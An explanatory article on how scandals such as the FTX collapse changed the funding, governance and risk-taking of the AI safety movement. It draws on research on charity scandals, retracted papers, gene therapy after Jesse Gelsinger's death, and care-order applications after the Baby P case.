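# How scandals changed the strategy and risk-taking of the AI safety movement

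## What counts as a trust shock, and how AI safety was organised before November 2022

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Its best-known organisations focus on catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI systems, or extinction. The field developed in the 2000s and 2010s as a small movement with a few large donors, many friends inside the leading AI companies, and close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

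The AI safety movement has had a hard few years since November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the movement's two largest backers. Reports of misconduct within the movement's communities followed. The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried and failed to remove its chief executive, and in 2026 the US government attacked effective altruism by name. Organisations responded by changing their boards, grants and public language. Judging whether those changes were wise is hard without some definitions and a picture of the field just before FTX collapsed.

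### Shocks and responses

A trust shock is an event that abruptly lowers the trust that donors, members, officials or the public place in an organisation or its associates, whether or not those associates did anything wrong. Suppose the treasurer of a children's football club empties its bank account. Parents stop paying fees in advance, and the council hesitates over the lease of the pitch. Parents at the club in the next town, which had nothing to do with the theft, ask to see its accounts too. This loss of trust in organisations that resemble or have links to the one that did wrong is called reputational spillover.

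Risk appetite is how much chance of failure, loss or public embarrassment an organisation accepts for a possible gain. A children's sports club that signs a five-year lease on a bigger ground, hoping enough new members will join to cover the rent, has a larger risk appetite than one that rents by the hour.

After the theft, the club might cancel its summer tour. This is retrenchment, which means cutting activities, commitments or public presence after a shock. The club might require two signatures on every payment. This is governance reform, a change to boards, controls, policies or legal structure that makes a failure less likely or catches it sooner. Or the club might stop inviting a good volunteer coach because the coach once shared a house with the treasurer. This is reputational hedging, which means avoiding people, causes, names or statements, even when they seem worthwhile, because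 association with them might be damaging.

It can be hard to tell from outside which of these is happening. A club with no money can't tour even if its committee is willing to take risks, so a drop in activity doesn't by itself show a drop in risk appetite. The effects also differ, since requiring two signatures takes a minute and makes theft harder, while dropping the coach protects no money and leaves the club without a coach.

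The sensible response depends on where the fault lies. In a scandal of wrongdoing, somebody inside the organisation broke the law or mistreated people, and governance reform addresses the cause. In a scandal of association, the wrongdoer is a donor, a friend or a namesake. Better checks on whose money the organisation takes can help, but other new internal controls do little. Outsiders mostly want a plain account of the tie and of what insiders knew. A political attack can happen without any misdeed. Opponents may use a real scandal, but they object to the group's aims or its allies, and cleaner finances won't change that. The group can argue back, look for allies in the other party, or avoid attention.

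An organisation that mistakes its own misconduct for a smear leaves the misconduct in place. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may give up good work to appease people who won't be satisfied. Real cases are mixed. The FTX fraud was wrongdoing at the exchange and affected the charities it funded by association, but what those charities' leaders should have noticed is a question about their own conduct.

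### Who was who in mid-2022

Many people in the field came from two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website about reasoning and AI risk that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was for years the main organisation working on how to make a very capable AI pursue what its makers intend. Effective altruism began in Oxford as an argument about charity, mainly about global poverty. Effective altruists took up AI largely because of longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions made today.

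The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran EA's conferences and online forum, and 80,000 Hours gave career advice that steered graduates towards AI safety jobs. The philosopher William MacAskill co-founded both. Both were legally part of Effective Ventures, a linked pair of British and American charities whose controls later proved weak. The whole EA movement was small. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), by its co-founder Benjamin Todd, estimated that the movement had about 7,400 active members across all causes, of whom some 2,600 were committed.

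A dozen or so groups did much of the safety work. MIRI was in Berkeley, as were two young nonprofits, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, and a university group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute. The Centre for the Governance of AI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) worked on policy.

Most of these depended to some degree on Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It advised Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it until 2023. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few other philanthropists were involved when Open Philanthropy began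 work on AI safety in 2015. Because little was known about what would help, it funded academic research, new institutions and specialist training, and deliberately backed people who disagreed with one another.

Smaller funders filled gaps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund made modest grants to individuals, partly with money from Open Philanthropy, so it was a less independent source of funding than it looked.

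In February 2022 a second very large funder launched, the FTX Foundation's Future Fund. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) listed its team as Nick Beckstead (who came from Open Philanthropy), Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. MacAskill, one of the movement's best-known advocates, was now also helping to distribute its newest large source of money.

The AI companies belonged to the same network. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all employed safety researchers, and former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic in 2021. According to 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy's grants to OpenAI and CSET were together large enough to distort its total for 2017. In 2022 Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic, according to *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* (2022). A nonprofit researcher could therefore depend on a grant from a donor who owned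 part of a company whose products the researcher was supposed to worry about.

### Two fortunes

How much of the money came from the two big donors? Todd made a rough estimate in July 2021 of the wealth that donors had committed to EA causes of every kind, from malaria nets to AI:

| Donor | Committed, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 49% |
| FTX team | 16.5 | 36% |
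| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 | 7% |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | 4% |
| Founders Pledge | 0.8 | 2% |
| Giving What We Can members | 0.5 | 1% |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | 1% |
| Total | 46.1 | 100% |

The first two rows make up about 85% of the total. Todd warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion, and the figures for smaller donors are partly guesses, but no plausible correction would change that share much. The concentration was probably greater for AI safety, because GiveWell's donors gave to global health. Without them, the two fortunes make up 91% of the total. A year later, Ugarte redid the calculation in *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet*, after Moskovitz's wealth had fallen and FTX's had risen. The total was $43 billion, and the two men still held about 80% of it.

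Actual giving was far smaller than the wealth donors had committed. Todd estimated it at around $420 million a year in early 2020, with 60% passing through Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's largest area was global health, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022).

*FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* (Lindmark, 2022) used self-described napkin maths to estimate the Future Fund's share of the longtermist part of the budget, which paid for AI safety. It assumed that in 2022 the Future Fund would give its promised minimum of $100 million and smaller donors would give about $50 million. The Future Fund's share would then be almost 40% if Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants stayed near $100 million, or 28% if they doubled. In either case, the two funders together would supply about four fifths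 of the money or a little more.

AI was one of several causes in that budget. Of the first $132 million that the Future Fund committed, $20 million went to AI, compared with $30 million for biological risks and $34 million for effective altruism itself. The Anthropic round was much larger than all of these, but it bought a stake in a company.

### The appetite for risk

Open Philanthropy publicly accepted a high risk of failure years before FTX existed. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) called tolerance for philanthropic risk a core value and said the organisation was open to work "more than 90%" likely to fail, provided the expected value (the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability) was high enough. Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good philanthropy does, in which case a funder who avoids failures will also miss the successes. In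 a 2017 talk, Karnofsky described this approach as a consistent theme of Open Philanthropy's grants (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) argued that the movement should respond to FTX's money with "judicious ambition". He recalled CEA's first office, a poorly lit room in the basement of an estate agent's, where starting pay was £15,000 a year and lunch was baguettes and hummus. By 2022, Bankman-Fried had an estimated $24 billion and planned to give away essentially all of it. MacAskill warned that the movement could fail by commission, through extravagance or harmful projects, or by omission, through thinking too small. He thought omission more likely, partly because nobody gets blamed for not founding an organisation.

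The argument about grants relied on a toy example. A funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, and 99 achieve nothing. The other uncovers a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the funder's next-best use of the money. That gain is worth $20 million and the 100 grants cost $10 million, so the funder did well even though 99% of the grants failed.

The arithmetic is right only if grants fail independently. Spreading money over many grants protects a funder against bad luck in any one of them, but not against losing its own money or reputation, which would hurt every grant at once. MacAskill saw part of this risk, writing that a bad reputation was among the leading threats to the community's existence. The worry was mostly about luxury, though, and MacAskill praised Bankman-Fried for being vegan and driving a Corolla.

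MacAskill's optimism about outreach also relied on FTX. MacAskill estimated that the movement had raised more than $30 billion by spending about $200 million, a ratio of 150 to 1. Even if FTX could not be repeated, MacAskill expected a ratio well above 10 to 1. The case for spending boldly could therefore survive the loss of FTX, but it would be much weaker.

The Future Fund went furthest: at launch it planned to give at least $100 million within the year and said it could give up to $1 billion. It wanted "massively scalable" projects, which could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Its main goal for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests" of ways to give money away.

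The fund's boldest test was regranting, which gave outsiders their own budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund approved the grants they recommended unless it found a problem. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) explained that staff would screen mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with the fund's charitable purpose. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants and did not plan to publish their names.

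Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that more than 100 people had such budgets by the end of June, and that the fund usually decided on their proposals within 72 hours. One law graduate got an answer within 24 hours and turned down a job at a firm to work on biosecurity policy. The AI grants included $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant on top of a language model, and $37,500 for one safety researcher. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly on AI safety.

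The fund's reputation for scattering money was a little unfair. Regrantors made 168 of its 262 grants, but these accounted for only $31 million. The fund also held an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and funded 4% of them for about $26 million. More than half the money, $73 million, went to 25 grants that staff picked. Speed and delegation mattered most for small sums to individuals, where a wrong choice costs little. But all the checks were on the people receiving the money.

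### Worries at the time

People inside the movement saw that its funding was fragile. In the 2021 estimate, Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash or to a competitor, and that its founders couldn't sell a large part of their stake without sinking the price. He advised individual givers to hold assets that would not fall along with Facebook and FTX. MacAskill wrote in May 2022 that total funding could drop a lot within five years, "especially if FTX crashes", but he still expected it to grow. He thought a second big donor made the movement safer than when it depended entirely on Moskovitz and Tuna.

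Markets were already falling. *Crypto markets, EA funding and optics* (2022) complained that the movement had come to treat cryptocurrency money as normal. By July, Todd (2022) was asking in *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* why the previous year's surplus of money over good projects seemed to have disappeared.

Others disliked how the money affected people. Young's *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022) was one of several forum posts that spring about free spending and how it looked. MacAskill also took seriously the risk that people would come to believe whatever got them funded. He offered regranting as a partial remedy, since people with unusual ideas could now approach several possible funders. Regranting let more people make funding decisions, but the money still came from one exchange.

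In the comments under the Future Fund's launch announcement, university grant administrators asked for the foundation's legal name, address and tax status, and one at the University of California, Irvine, said they could not confirm that it was a registered charity. These routine questions came closer to the fund's real weakness than the essays did. The essayists feared falling prices and a bad image, and those fears would not have led anyone to ask how FTX handled its customers' money.

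Lewars (2022) published *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding* four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Lewars, who ran a charity that recruits donors, wrote that in that year's discussions even people who acknowledged the dependence on two sources of money had rarely let it change their forecasts. Lewars suspected that some grantees had made the same mistake, for instance by buying fixed assets that were expensive to run.

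## What scandals do to charities

Most research on how scandals affect good causes is about ordinary charities with many small donors. *Nonprofit scandals* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2023) systematically reviews this research and proposes a framework for it, covering ethical violations, trust, donations, apology and governance.

The evidence comes from experiments and from records of what donors gave. In the experiments, people read about a charity that has misbehaved, then say what they think of it or how much they would give. This method can show cause and effect, but the money is usually imaginary. The records cover real donations, but a charity in trouble may also lose staff and cut back its fundraising, so it is hard to tell how much of a fall in income comes from donors' anger.

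### Why charities fall further

When a charity misbehaves, people might give it the benefit of the doubt because of its good works, or they might react more harshly because they expect more of a charity. *The Moral Disillusionment Model of Organizational Transgressions* (Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) tested both ideas in three experiments with 1,372 people.

Participants rated an online clothing shop called GlobalDress, which the researchers had invented but presented as real. Some read that it was an ordinary company, and others that it was a charity. Everyone then read bad news about it and rated it again. In the first experiment, the news was that the chief executive had stolen $50,000. In the second, it was that several directors had paid for sex on business trips to developing countries. In the third, it was that a factory that made clothes for the shop employed twelve-year-olds.

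In each experiment, trust in the charity fell further than trust in the company. In the third, trust fell from 6.01 to 2.64 on a seven-point scale for the charity and from 5.06 to 2.36 for the company. Participants also reported that the charity's behaviour clashed more with their expectations, which fits the idea of disillusionment. The charity lost most or all of its initial lead in trust, but it did not end up less trusted than the company.

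The news about paying for sex hurt a charity whose mission was to help women more than it hurt an environmental charity. Trust fell less when only one manager had known about the factory than when the whole board had known, and this was equally true of charities and companies. A reputation for good products and service did not reduce the damage.

The evidence that scandals hurt charities more than companies is stronger for trust than for behaviour. In the second and third experiments, people's willingness to buy from the shop fell by about the same amount whether it was a charity or a company, although their willingness to recommend it fell more for the charity. In another pair of experiments, one of which used real organisations, people were not significantly more inclined to attack nonprofits online than companies. Still, a movement that advertises unusual care about doing good, as effective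 altruism does, should probably expect a steep fall in trust when one of its best-known members turns out to be a fraud.

In two later experiments on fraud and sexual exploitation, with 805 people, an apology restored part of the lost trust and support, and so did a statement that acknowledged the scandal without apologising. Charities recovered no faster than companies did.

### How much money leaves

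Annual donations to a nonprofit fall by an estimated 42.4% after a newspaper reports that its top managers embezzled money, according to data on wrongdoing between 1995 and 2002. The cost of raising each dollar also rises by 4.8 cents on average. These were thefts by senior managers that a newspaper thought worth reporting, so most other scandals probably reduce donations by less.

A large charity can also lose much of its income after a scandal. The breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen raised nearly $350 million in 2011 and $198 million in 2015, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2018), a fall of about 43%. In early 2012 it had cut off grants to Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, then reversed the decision within days, angering people on both sides. The dispute involved no theft. The two annual totals can't show how much of the fall it caused, but a political dispute may well cost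 a charity as much as a theft.

The most detailed evidence comes from US tax forms. American charities other than churches must report any "significant diversion of assets" that they have detected since their last annual filing (Fortune, 2026). *Spreading the News* used these reports to track donations after a loss. Donations fell, and they fell more when the press covered the case. Larger losses and vaguer explanations also made the fall worse, but only when there was press coverage, presumably because few donors read tax forms unless news reports prompt them to.

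In the same study, charities lost less support when they reported recovering more of the money or improving their governance. This is some of the best evidence that governance reform helps charities keep donors' support. It isn't conclusive, because a charity that recovers its money may have been better run in the first place, and its donors may have known that.

### Does owning up help?

Crisis advisers usually tell charities to break bad news themselves. Willems and Faulk (2019), in *Does voluntary disclosure matter when nonprofit organizations violate stakeholder trust?*, ran three experiments to see whether this works. They asked American adults to imagine that they had given $100 last year to EarthLove, an invented charity, and to say how much they would give this year. In the largest experiment, with 2,371 people, those who read nothing about a fraud offered $101.50 on average. The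 others read about a fraud, and the average gifts they offered were:

| How the fraud came out | One employee at fault | Three board members at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | $74.28 | $58.88 |
| The charity disclosed it | $77.98 | $64.21 |
| A newspaper reported it | $75.72 | $54.82 |
| Both | $73.35 | $55.42 |

The fraud itself accounted for most of the fall in giving. When board members were at fault and no source was given for the news, gifts fell by 42%, almost exactly the fall estimated from real newspaper reports. The match is probably luck, since one figure comes from hypothetical gifts. Disclosure by the charity recovered about $5 of the $43 lost, and the differences between the four rows were not statistically significant in either column.

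That doesn't prove disclosure is useless. Willems and Faulk chose a sample large enough to detect whether disclosure recovered a quarter of the loss in the board case, but the benefit they saw was about an eighth. They also asked people how much they trusted the charity. In the board case, the answers did differ significantly depending on how the fraud came to light, and they suggest that disclosure might begin a slower repair.

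Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, however, found from tax records that charities suffered less financially if they volunteered information in their filings about a fraud. Harris told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that charities can limit the fall in donations if they "get out in front of the fraud".

The two results may not conflict, because the experiment changed a sentence about who broke the news, while charities filling in tax forms can explain what went missing and what they have done about it. Donors may care much more about whether the money was recovered than about who disclosed the loss first.

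*Do accounting disclosures help or hinder individual donors’ trust repair* distinguishes "reasoned" donors, whose trust accounting disclosures can repair, from "emotional" donors, whose trust they don't seem to repair and may damage further. Annual filings appear long after the event, as *Call Me Maybe?* (2026) points out, so a charity has to decide whether to tell its donors sooner.

### Who stays and which charities survive

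Jedicke, Nolte and Lindenmeier surveyed 415 German volunteers between September 2022 and January 2023 for *Volunteer Responses to Scandals in Nonprofit Organizations*, using fictional cases in which a board had mismanaged funds. The scandals reduced volunteers' willingness to donate by more than they reduced their willingness to keep volunteering. A March 2026 research note on the study explains that volunteers have friends at the charity and see the work as part of their identity, while a donor can stop giving without anyone noticing.

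The note advises charities to apologise, point to their programmes' successes and offer context that helps volunteers justify the criticised behaviour. The last piece of advice is worrying because volunteers who have talked themselves into excusing a board are unlikely to notice its next mistake, and the people closest to an organisation are often the best placed to do so. This kind of loyalty could keep a community going after a scandal while leaving the cause in place.

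Some charities close after a scandal. Archambeault and Webber, summarizing their research in The Conversation, reported that one in four of the charities they studied had shut for good within three years of the public learning of a fraud. Overall, nonprofits became defunct at a rate of between 4% and 16% from 2000 to 2012.

Older charities and those with bigger budgets were more likely to survive fraud. The United Way in Washington, D.C., which raised more than $90 million a year, lost almost $500,000 to its former head. It cut some services but stayed open. A West Virginia food pantry that 1,200 people depended on lost a little over $50,000 and had to close for two months in 2009. Charities were also less likely to survive when an executive rather than a junior employee had committed the fraud, and when the charity had cheated the public rather than been stolen from.

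Archambeault and Webber recommend the usual controls, such as limits on who can sign cheques, whistleblower tip lines, and trustees who understand accounts. Several AI safety groups in 2022 were young and small, like the charities that fared worst, but most had not committed fraud. They risked losing funding they were counting on.

### Oxfam in 2018

In February 2018 *The Times* reported that Oxfam staff working in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake had paid for sex. The British charity had investigated in 2011. It sacked four people, and three others resigned, including the country director. Oxfam told the charity regulator about misconduct at the time but not the full details, so much of the anger in 2018 was about what it had not disclosed.

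Nearly all of Oxfam's regular donors kept giving at first. About 7,000 people cancelled their regular donations in the first days of the scandal. That was less than 2% of those who gave by direct debit, according to an official at the Institute of Fundraising quoted by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company. These figures imply that Oxfam had more than 350,000 such donors.

Pressure from a single large funder, the British government, mattered more. Oxfam agreed to stop bidding for new government money until ministers were satisfied with its standards. Its deputy chief executive resigned within days of the first report, and its chief executive announced his departure in May 2018. By June 2018 Oxfam was planning £16 million of cuts, including jobs and aid programmes, and Haiti had withdrawn the British charity's right to work there. The regulator issued an official warning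 in 2019.

Oxfam's scandal involved wrongdoing, so governance reform was the right response, and the charity rewrote its policies on protecting the people it served. But press coverage went beyond that failure. Right-leaning newspapers concentrated on scandal and hypocrisy, while left-leaning ones wrote more about systemic problems and reform. Better safeguarding could answer criticism of systemic problems, but it was unlikely to satisfy people who already disliked foreign aid.

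### Do innocent charities lose or gain?

When donors leave a charity, they may stop giving to similar charities too, or they may give to one of its rivals instead. There is decent evidence for both.

*Once bitten, twice shy* (Chou, Myung and Hsu, 2022) reports six studies, some using economic games and some using real donations to charities. People who had seen someone betray trust were less likely to trust a newcomer from the same named group. The distrust did not extend to newcomers outside that group.

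Xu (2022), in *Spillovers in the Charitable Market*, found the opposite in donations. After a charity's reputation suffered a large blow, donations to similar charities rose. Xu identified these blows from media coverage and found the most similar charities by comparing the texts of mission statements. The effect did not appear when Xu grouped charities by official sector, which suggests that donors look for a charity with the same purpose rather than one in the same broad category.

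*Donor Anger at Sexual Harassment Hurts Charities* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2020) reports on a poll of more than 3,100 people in the United States and Canada. Among donors who cut or stopped their gifts after hearing of an incident of sexual harassment, nearly 39% said they had also held back a planned gift to another charity with a similar mission. More than 47% of the Americans in this group said they had given to a similar charity instead. The poll didn't measure dollar amounts, so it doesn't show whether similar charities gained or lost money overall.

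The two sets of results fit together fairly well if donors who still care about the cause look for someone else to pursue it but avoid anyone who carries the same label as the wrongdoer. If so, an AI safety group that called itself part of effective altruism stood to lose more from a scandal in the movement than a group doing the same work under another name. Dropping the label could then protect a group's income even if it changed nothing else. None of these studies tested this directly.

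*Losing my religion* (Bottan and Perez-Truglia, 2015) tracked what happened in US communities after more than 3,000 Catholic abuse scandals between 1980 and 2010. People in those communities left the church, and charitable giving fell. According to the National Catholic Reporter, the drop in giving spread to all social services there, including ones the church did not run.

Bottan and Perez-Truglia estimated that the lost donations could come to $2.36 billion a year. At that rate, two years of lost donations would exceed the roughly $3 billion that, according to UCLA Anderson Review, the Catholic Church had paid in judgments and settlements over several decades. A likely explanation is that people get into the habit of giving at their parish, and are no longer asked to give once they stop attending. Effective altruism's local groups and conferences also recruited donors, as well as staff,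 so a scandal that emptied them could harm organisations that nobody blamed.

### What small donors can't show

Nearly all of these studies are about the average behaviour of many people who give modest sums, which is a poor guide to a field that depends on two fortunes. Suppose a charity raises $1 million a year from 10,000 people. If a scandal cuts their giving by 42%, the charity still has $580,000 and can run a smaller programme. Now suppose one foundation gives $800,000 of the million. If the foundation stays and the small donors cut their giving by 42%, the charity keeps $916,000. If the foundation also leaves, the charity keeps $116,000 and probably closes.

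A few people decide whether a foundation stops funding a charity after a scandal, and surveys of small donors can't predict what they will do. They can ask the chief executive directly what happened, and they can negotiate. After the Humane Society of the United States lost its chief executive over harassment allegations in 2018, some funders waited to see its leaders act before committing more money, its spokeswoman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The charity reported that its income recovered. A large funder who makes reform a condition of the next grant could do more to improve governance than thousands of people cancelling direct debits. The same funder could also ask the charity to be cautious or silent on subjects unrelated to the scandal.

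Most of the research is about how donors react when a charity does wrong. In the FTX scandal the donor did wrong, and the charities lost their funding from it whether or not anyone still trusted them. They also had to decide what to do about money they had already received. There is much less evidence on that problem, and charities seem poorly prepared for it. In a survey of 52 fundraising professionals, half had come across donors with a tainted reputation, and almost two thirds reported having no direct policy on how to deal with them.

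## What scandals do to professions, sciences and social movements

Donors react to scandals, but so do colleagues, regulators and rivals, who can change a field without moving any money. Some of the best evidence on how they behave comes from medical research, where journals publicly retract bad papers and scientists' citations record whose work they rely on.

### Retracted papers and their neighbours

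In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Less than a year later the journal retracted the paper, and investigators found fraud. South Korea's government reduced its investment in stem cell research for five years, and some scientists elsewhere left the field. In late 2007 a Harvard team showed that some of Hwang's lesser claims contained useful ideas about other ways to make such cells.

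*Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) examines how often a bad paper harms the good research around it. It starts with 1,104 retracted biomedical papers and uses the "related articles" feature of PubMed, the US database of medical research, to find earlier papers by other people on the same narrow topics. The feature matches papers by subject keywords, which professional indexers assign, so scientists can't relabel their own papers to distance them from a scandal.

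Citations to any paper rise and then fall as it ages, so a fall after a retraction would prove little by itself. The study therefore compared each related paper with the papers printed immediately before and after it in the same issue of the same journal. These controls matched the related papers in age and journal prestige but covered other topics. Before the retraction, citations to the two groups followed the same trend. Afterwards, citations to the related papers fell about 6% relative to the controls, and the gap widened over the following years with no sign of recovery. Estimates of the drop for different groups of related papers were mostly between 5% and 10%.

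The retracted papers lost 69% of their citations, while neighbouring papers lost 6%. But each retracted paper had about 60 neighbours on average, and together these lost about 75 citations, roughly equivalent to deleting a paper in the field's top 7% for citations.

The fields also shrank. After a retraction of worthless results, a field produced about 27% fewer new papers than control fields, which the researchers built around papers printed next to the retracted ones. Funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, fell by about three quarters. The funding figure probably exaggerates the loss, because the study counted only grants that led to a paper in the field within three years. Fewer papers would therefore lower the measured funding even if the agency gave just as much.

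### Learning or stigma

Scientists can have good reason to leave a field after a fraud. If the exciting result was fake, the field may be less promising than everyone thought. But they may also leave because they fear that colleagues will think less of them for staying, and then good research goes undone.

To separate the two motives, Azoulay and his co-authors first compared the reasons for retraction. When the findings still stood, for example because a publisher had printed a paper twice, neighbouring papers lost no citations. When the findings were worthless, neighbouring papers lost 7.8% of their citations if the authors had cheated, and on average none if they had made an honest mistake. Scientists had equally little to build on after fraud as after a mistake, so the difference looks like stigma.

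They then compared citations by academics with citations by scientists at companies, who presumably care less about their standing among professors and more about whether a product will work. Both groups cited the retracted papers about 73% less. Academics also cited the neighbouring papers about 5% less, while company scientists cited them almost as often as before.

Neither comparison is conclusive. A fraud might make people suspect more undetected fraud in related work, which would be a good reason to stay away. Company research is also more applied, and academics hardly reduced their citations to the few related papers that a patent had cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stigma explains at least part of the loss, but didn't estimate how much.

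Older papers that the retracted paper had cited received about 6% more citations after the retraction, perhaps because the scientists who stayed in the field went back to work they could trust. This resembles the way donors leave a charity after a scandal for one with a similar mission.

### When the scandal follows the person

*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) compared 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had their names on a retracted paper with 759 who had written the papers printed next to the retracted ones. The study counted citations only to papers the scientists had published before the retraction, and left out papers in the same narrow subfield as the retracted one, since those would lose citations anyway. The remaining papers hadn't changed, so a fall in their citations should show that people had changed their minds about the author.

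These older papers lost about 10% of their citations, and the loss grew over time. The average loss was 17.6% after misconduct and 8.2% after an honest mistake. Eminent scientists lost the most, nearly 20%, but only when the cause was misconduct. Only 24 of the 376 scientists were clearly blamed. Most of the others lost standing because their names were on a bad paper, though nobody had shown that they caused the problem.

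The authors explain the pattern with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let r be the probability, in colleagues' eyes, that a scientist is reliable. Suppose that unreliable scientists have retractions α times as often as reliable ones. After a retraction, the probability falls to

r / (r + α(1 − r)).

Suppose an eminent scientist has r = 0.8 and a less distinguished one has r = 0.3. An honest mistake is weak evidence, so we set α to 2. The eminent scientist falls to 0.67 and the other to 0.18, so they lose about the same amount (0.13 and 0.12). Misconduct is stronger evidence, so we set α to 25. The eminent scientist then falls to 0.14, a loss of 0.66, while the other loses only 0.28 because there was less to lose. The same arithmetic could explain why trust in a charity fell further than trust in a company in the experiments with the invented clothing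 shop.

The rule describes what colleagues did, but they may have been wrong about α. Among scientists with retractions, the eminent were about as likely as the others to have committed misconduct rather than made a mistake, so colleagues shouldn't have inferred so much more from misconduct than from a mistake. They may have overreacted because newspapers cover the frauds of famous scientists, so more people hear about them.

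### Gene therapy after 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a safety trial of gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. Diet and medication were controlling his inherited metabolic disorder, and he joined to help others who had it. The researchers used a modified cold virus to carry a working gene into his liver cells, and he died from a severe immune reaction to the virus.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accused the researchers of repeatedly and deliberately violating the trial's rules. According to Scientific American's *The Quest to Overcome Gene Therapy's Failures*, the FDA suspended all research at the university's gene therapy institute. It also barred the institute and James Wilson, whose laboratory had developed the treatment, from human trials for at least five years. *20 Years of Legislation* recounts that regulators also tightened their oversight of the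 field.

Five of 20 children in European gene therapy trials for a severe immune deficiency developed leukaemia, and one died. In January 2003 the FDA halted all trials that used the same broad class of virus in blood stem cells, though it eased the ban in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. In Milan, Maria Grazia Roncarolo's team was allowed to enrol only one patient at a time, and took eight years to treat the first 14.

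After Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial, funding became scarce, some laboratories closed and many researchers moved to other subjects. *Gene therapies development* links drops in the number of new trials to published reports of harm to patients. Guangping Gao, who was at the University of Pennsylvania at the time but had no part in the trial, described a "five-to-10-year dark age" in Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*.

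Richard Jude Samulski of the University of North Carolina had spent years on a different carrier, adeno-associated virus, which doesn't cause disease in humans and had played no part in Gelsinger's death or the leukaemia cases. Even so, in the mid-2000s he avoided the words "gene therapy". He told people he worked on "biological nanoparticles", and tried to trademark the term.

Some of these reactions were sensible. After the cold virus killed a patient, Wilson and others went back to the laboratory to find out why, then switched to Samulski's safer virus. Enrolling patients one at a time was slow, but it limited the harm if a treatment turned out to cause cancer. The loss of money and respectability for research on the safer virus is harder to defend, because that research needed support more than ever once the older method had failed. Parents of sick children set up foundations that kept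 some laboratories open. Their children had no other treatment, so they had good reason to care more about whether the therapy might work than about the field's reputation.

Gene therapy recovered. In 2009 Roncarolo's team reported that it had successfully treated an immune deficiency without causing leukaemia, and in December 2017 the FDA approved its first therapy that used adeno-associated virus. Nobody knows how much sooner the field would have recovered with steadier funding, because researchers spent some of the delay making the treatments safe.

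### Social workers after Baby P

After a scandal, the cautious response for an English social worker may be to do more. Peter Connelly, whom newspapers called Baby P, died of abuse in August 2007 in Haringey, a London borough whose council was responsible for protecting him. His case became national news in November 2008. The next month, the minister for children's services asked councils across England to review all their current cases.

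A council that believes a child is at risk of serious harm can ask a family court for a care order, which gives the council parental responsibility. Cafcass, the public body that looks after children's interests in these courts, counts the applications. It received 496 in October 2008. Its figures for some of the following months appeared in Children & Young People Now's *Care proceeding applications soar after Baby P case* (2009) and in Community Care, a social work magazine:

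| Month | Care applications | Same month a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 592 | 539 |
| December 2008 | 716 | 422 |
| March 2009 | 739 | 536 |
| June 2009 | 787 | 368 |

The last row makes the effect look larger than it was. In April 2008 a new court procedure began requiring councils to do more preparation before applying, and applications dropped for a few months. *The impact of the Baby Peter case on applications for care orders* (Macleod, Hart and colleagues, 2010) shows that they were already recovering between July and September, before the publicity. But a recovery can't explain why applications rose well past their old level, from 6,323 in the year to March 2008 to 10,218 in the year to March 2012. After the notorious death of another child, Victoria Climbié, in 2000, demand had peaked and then fallen back within months.

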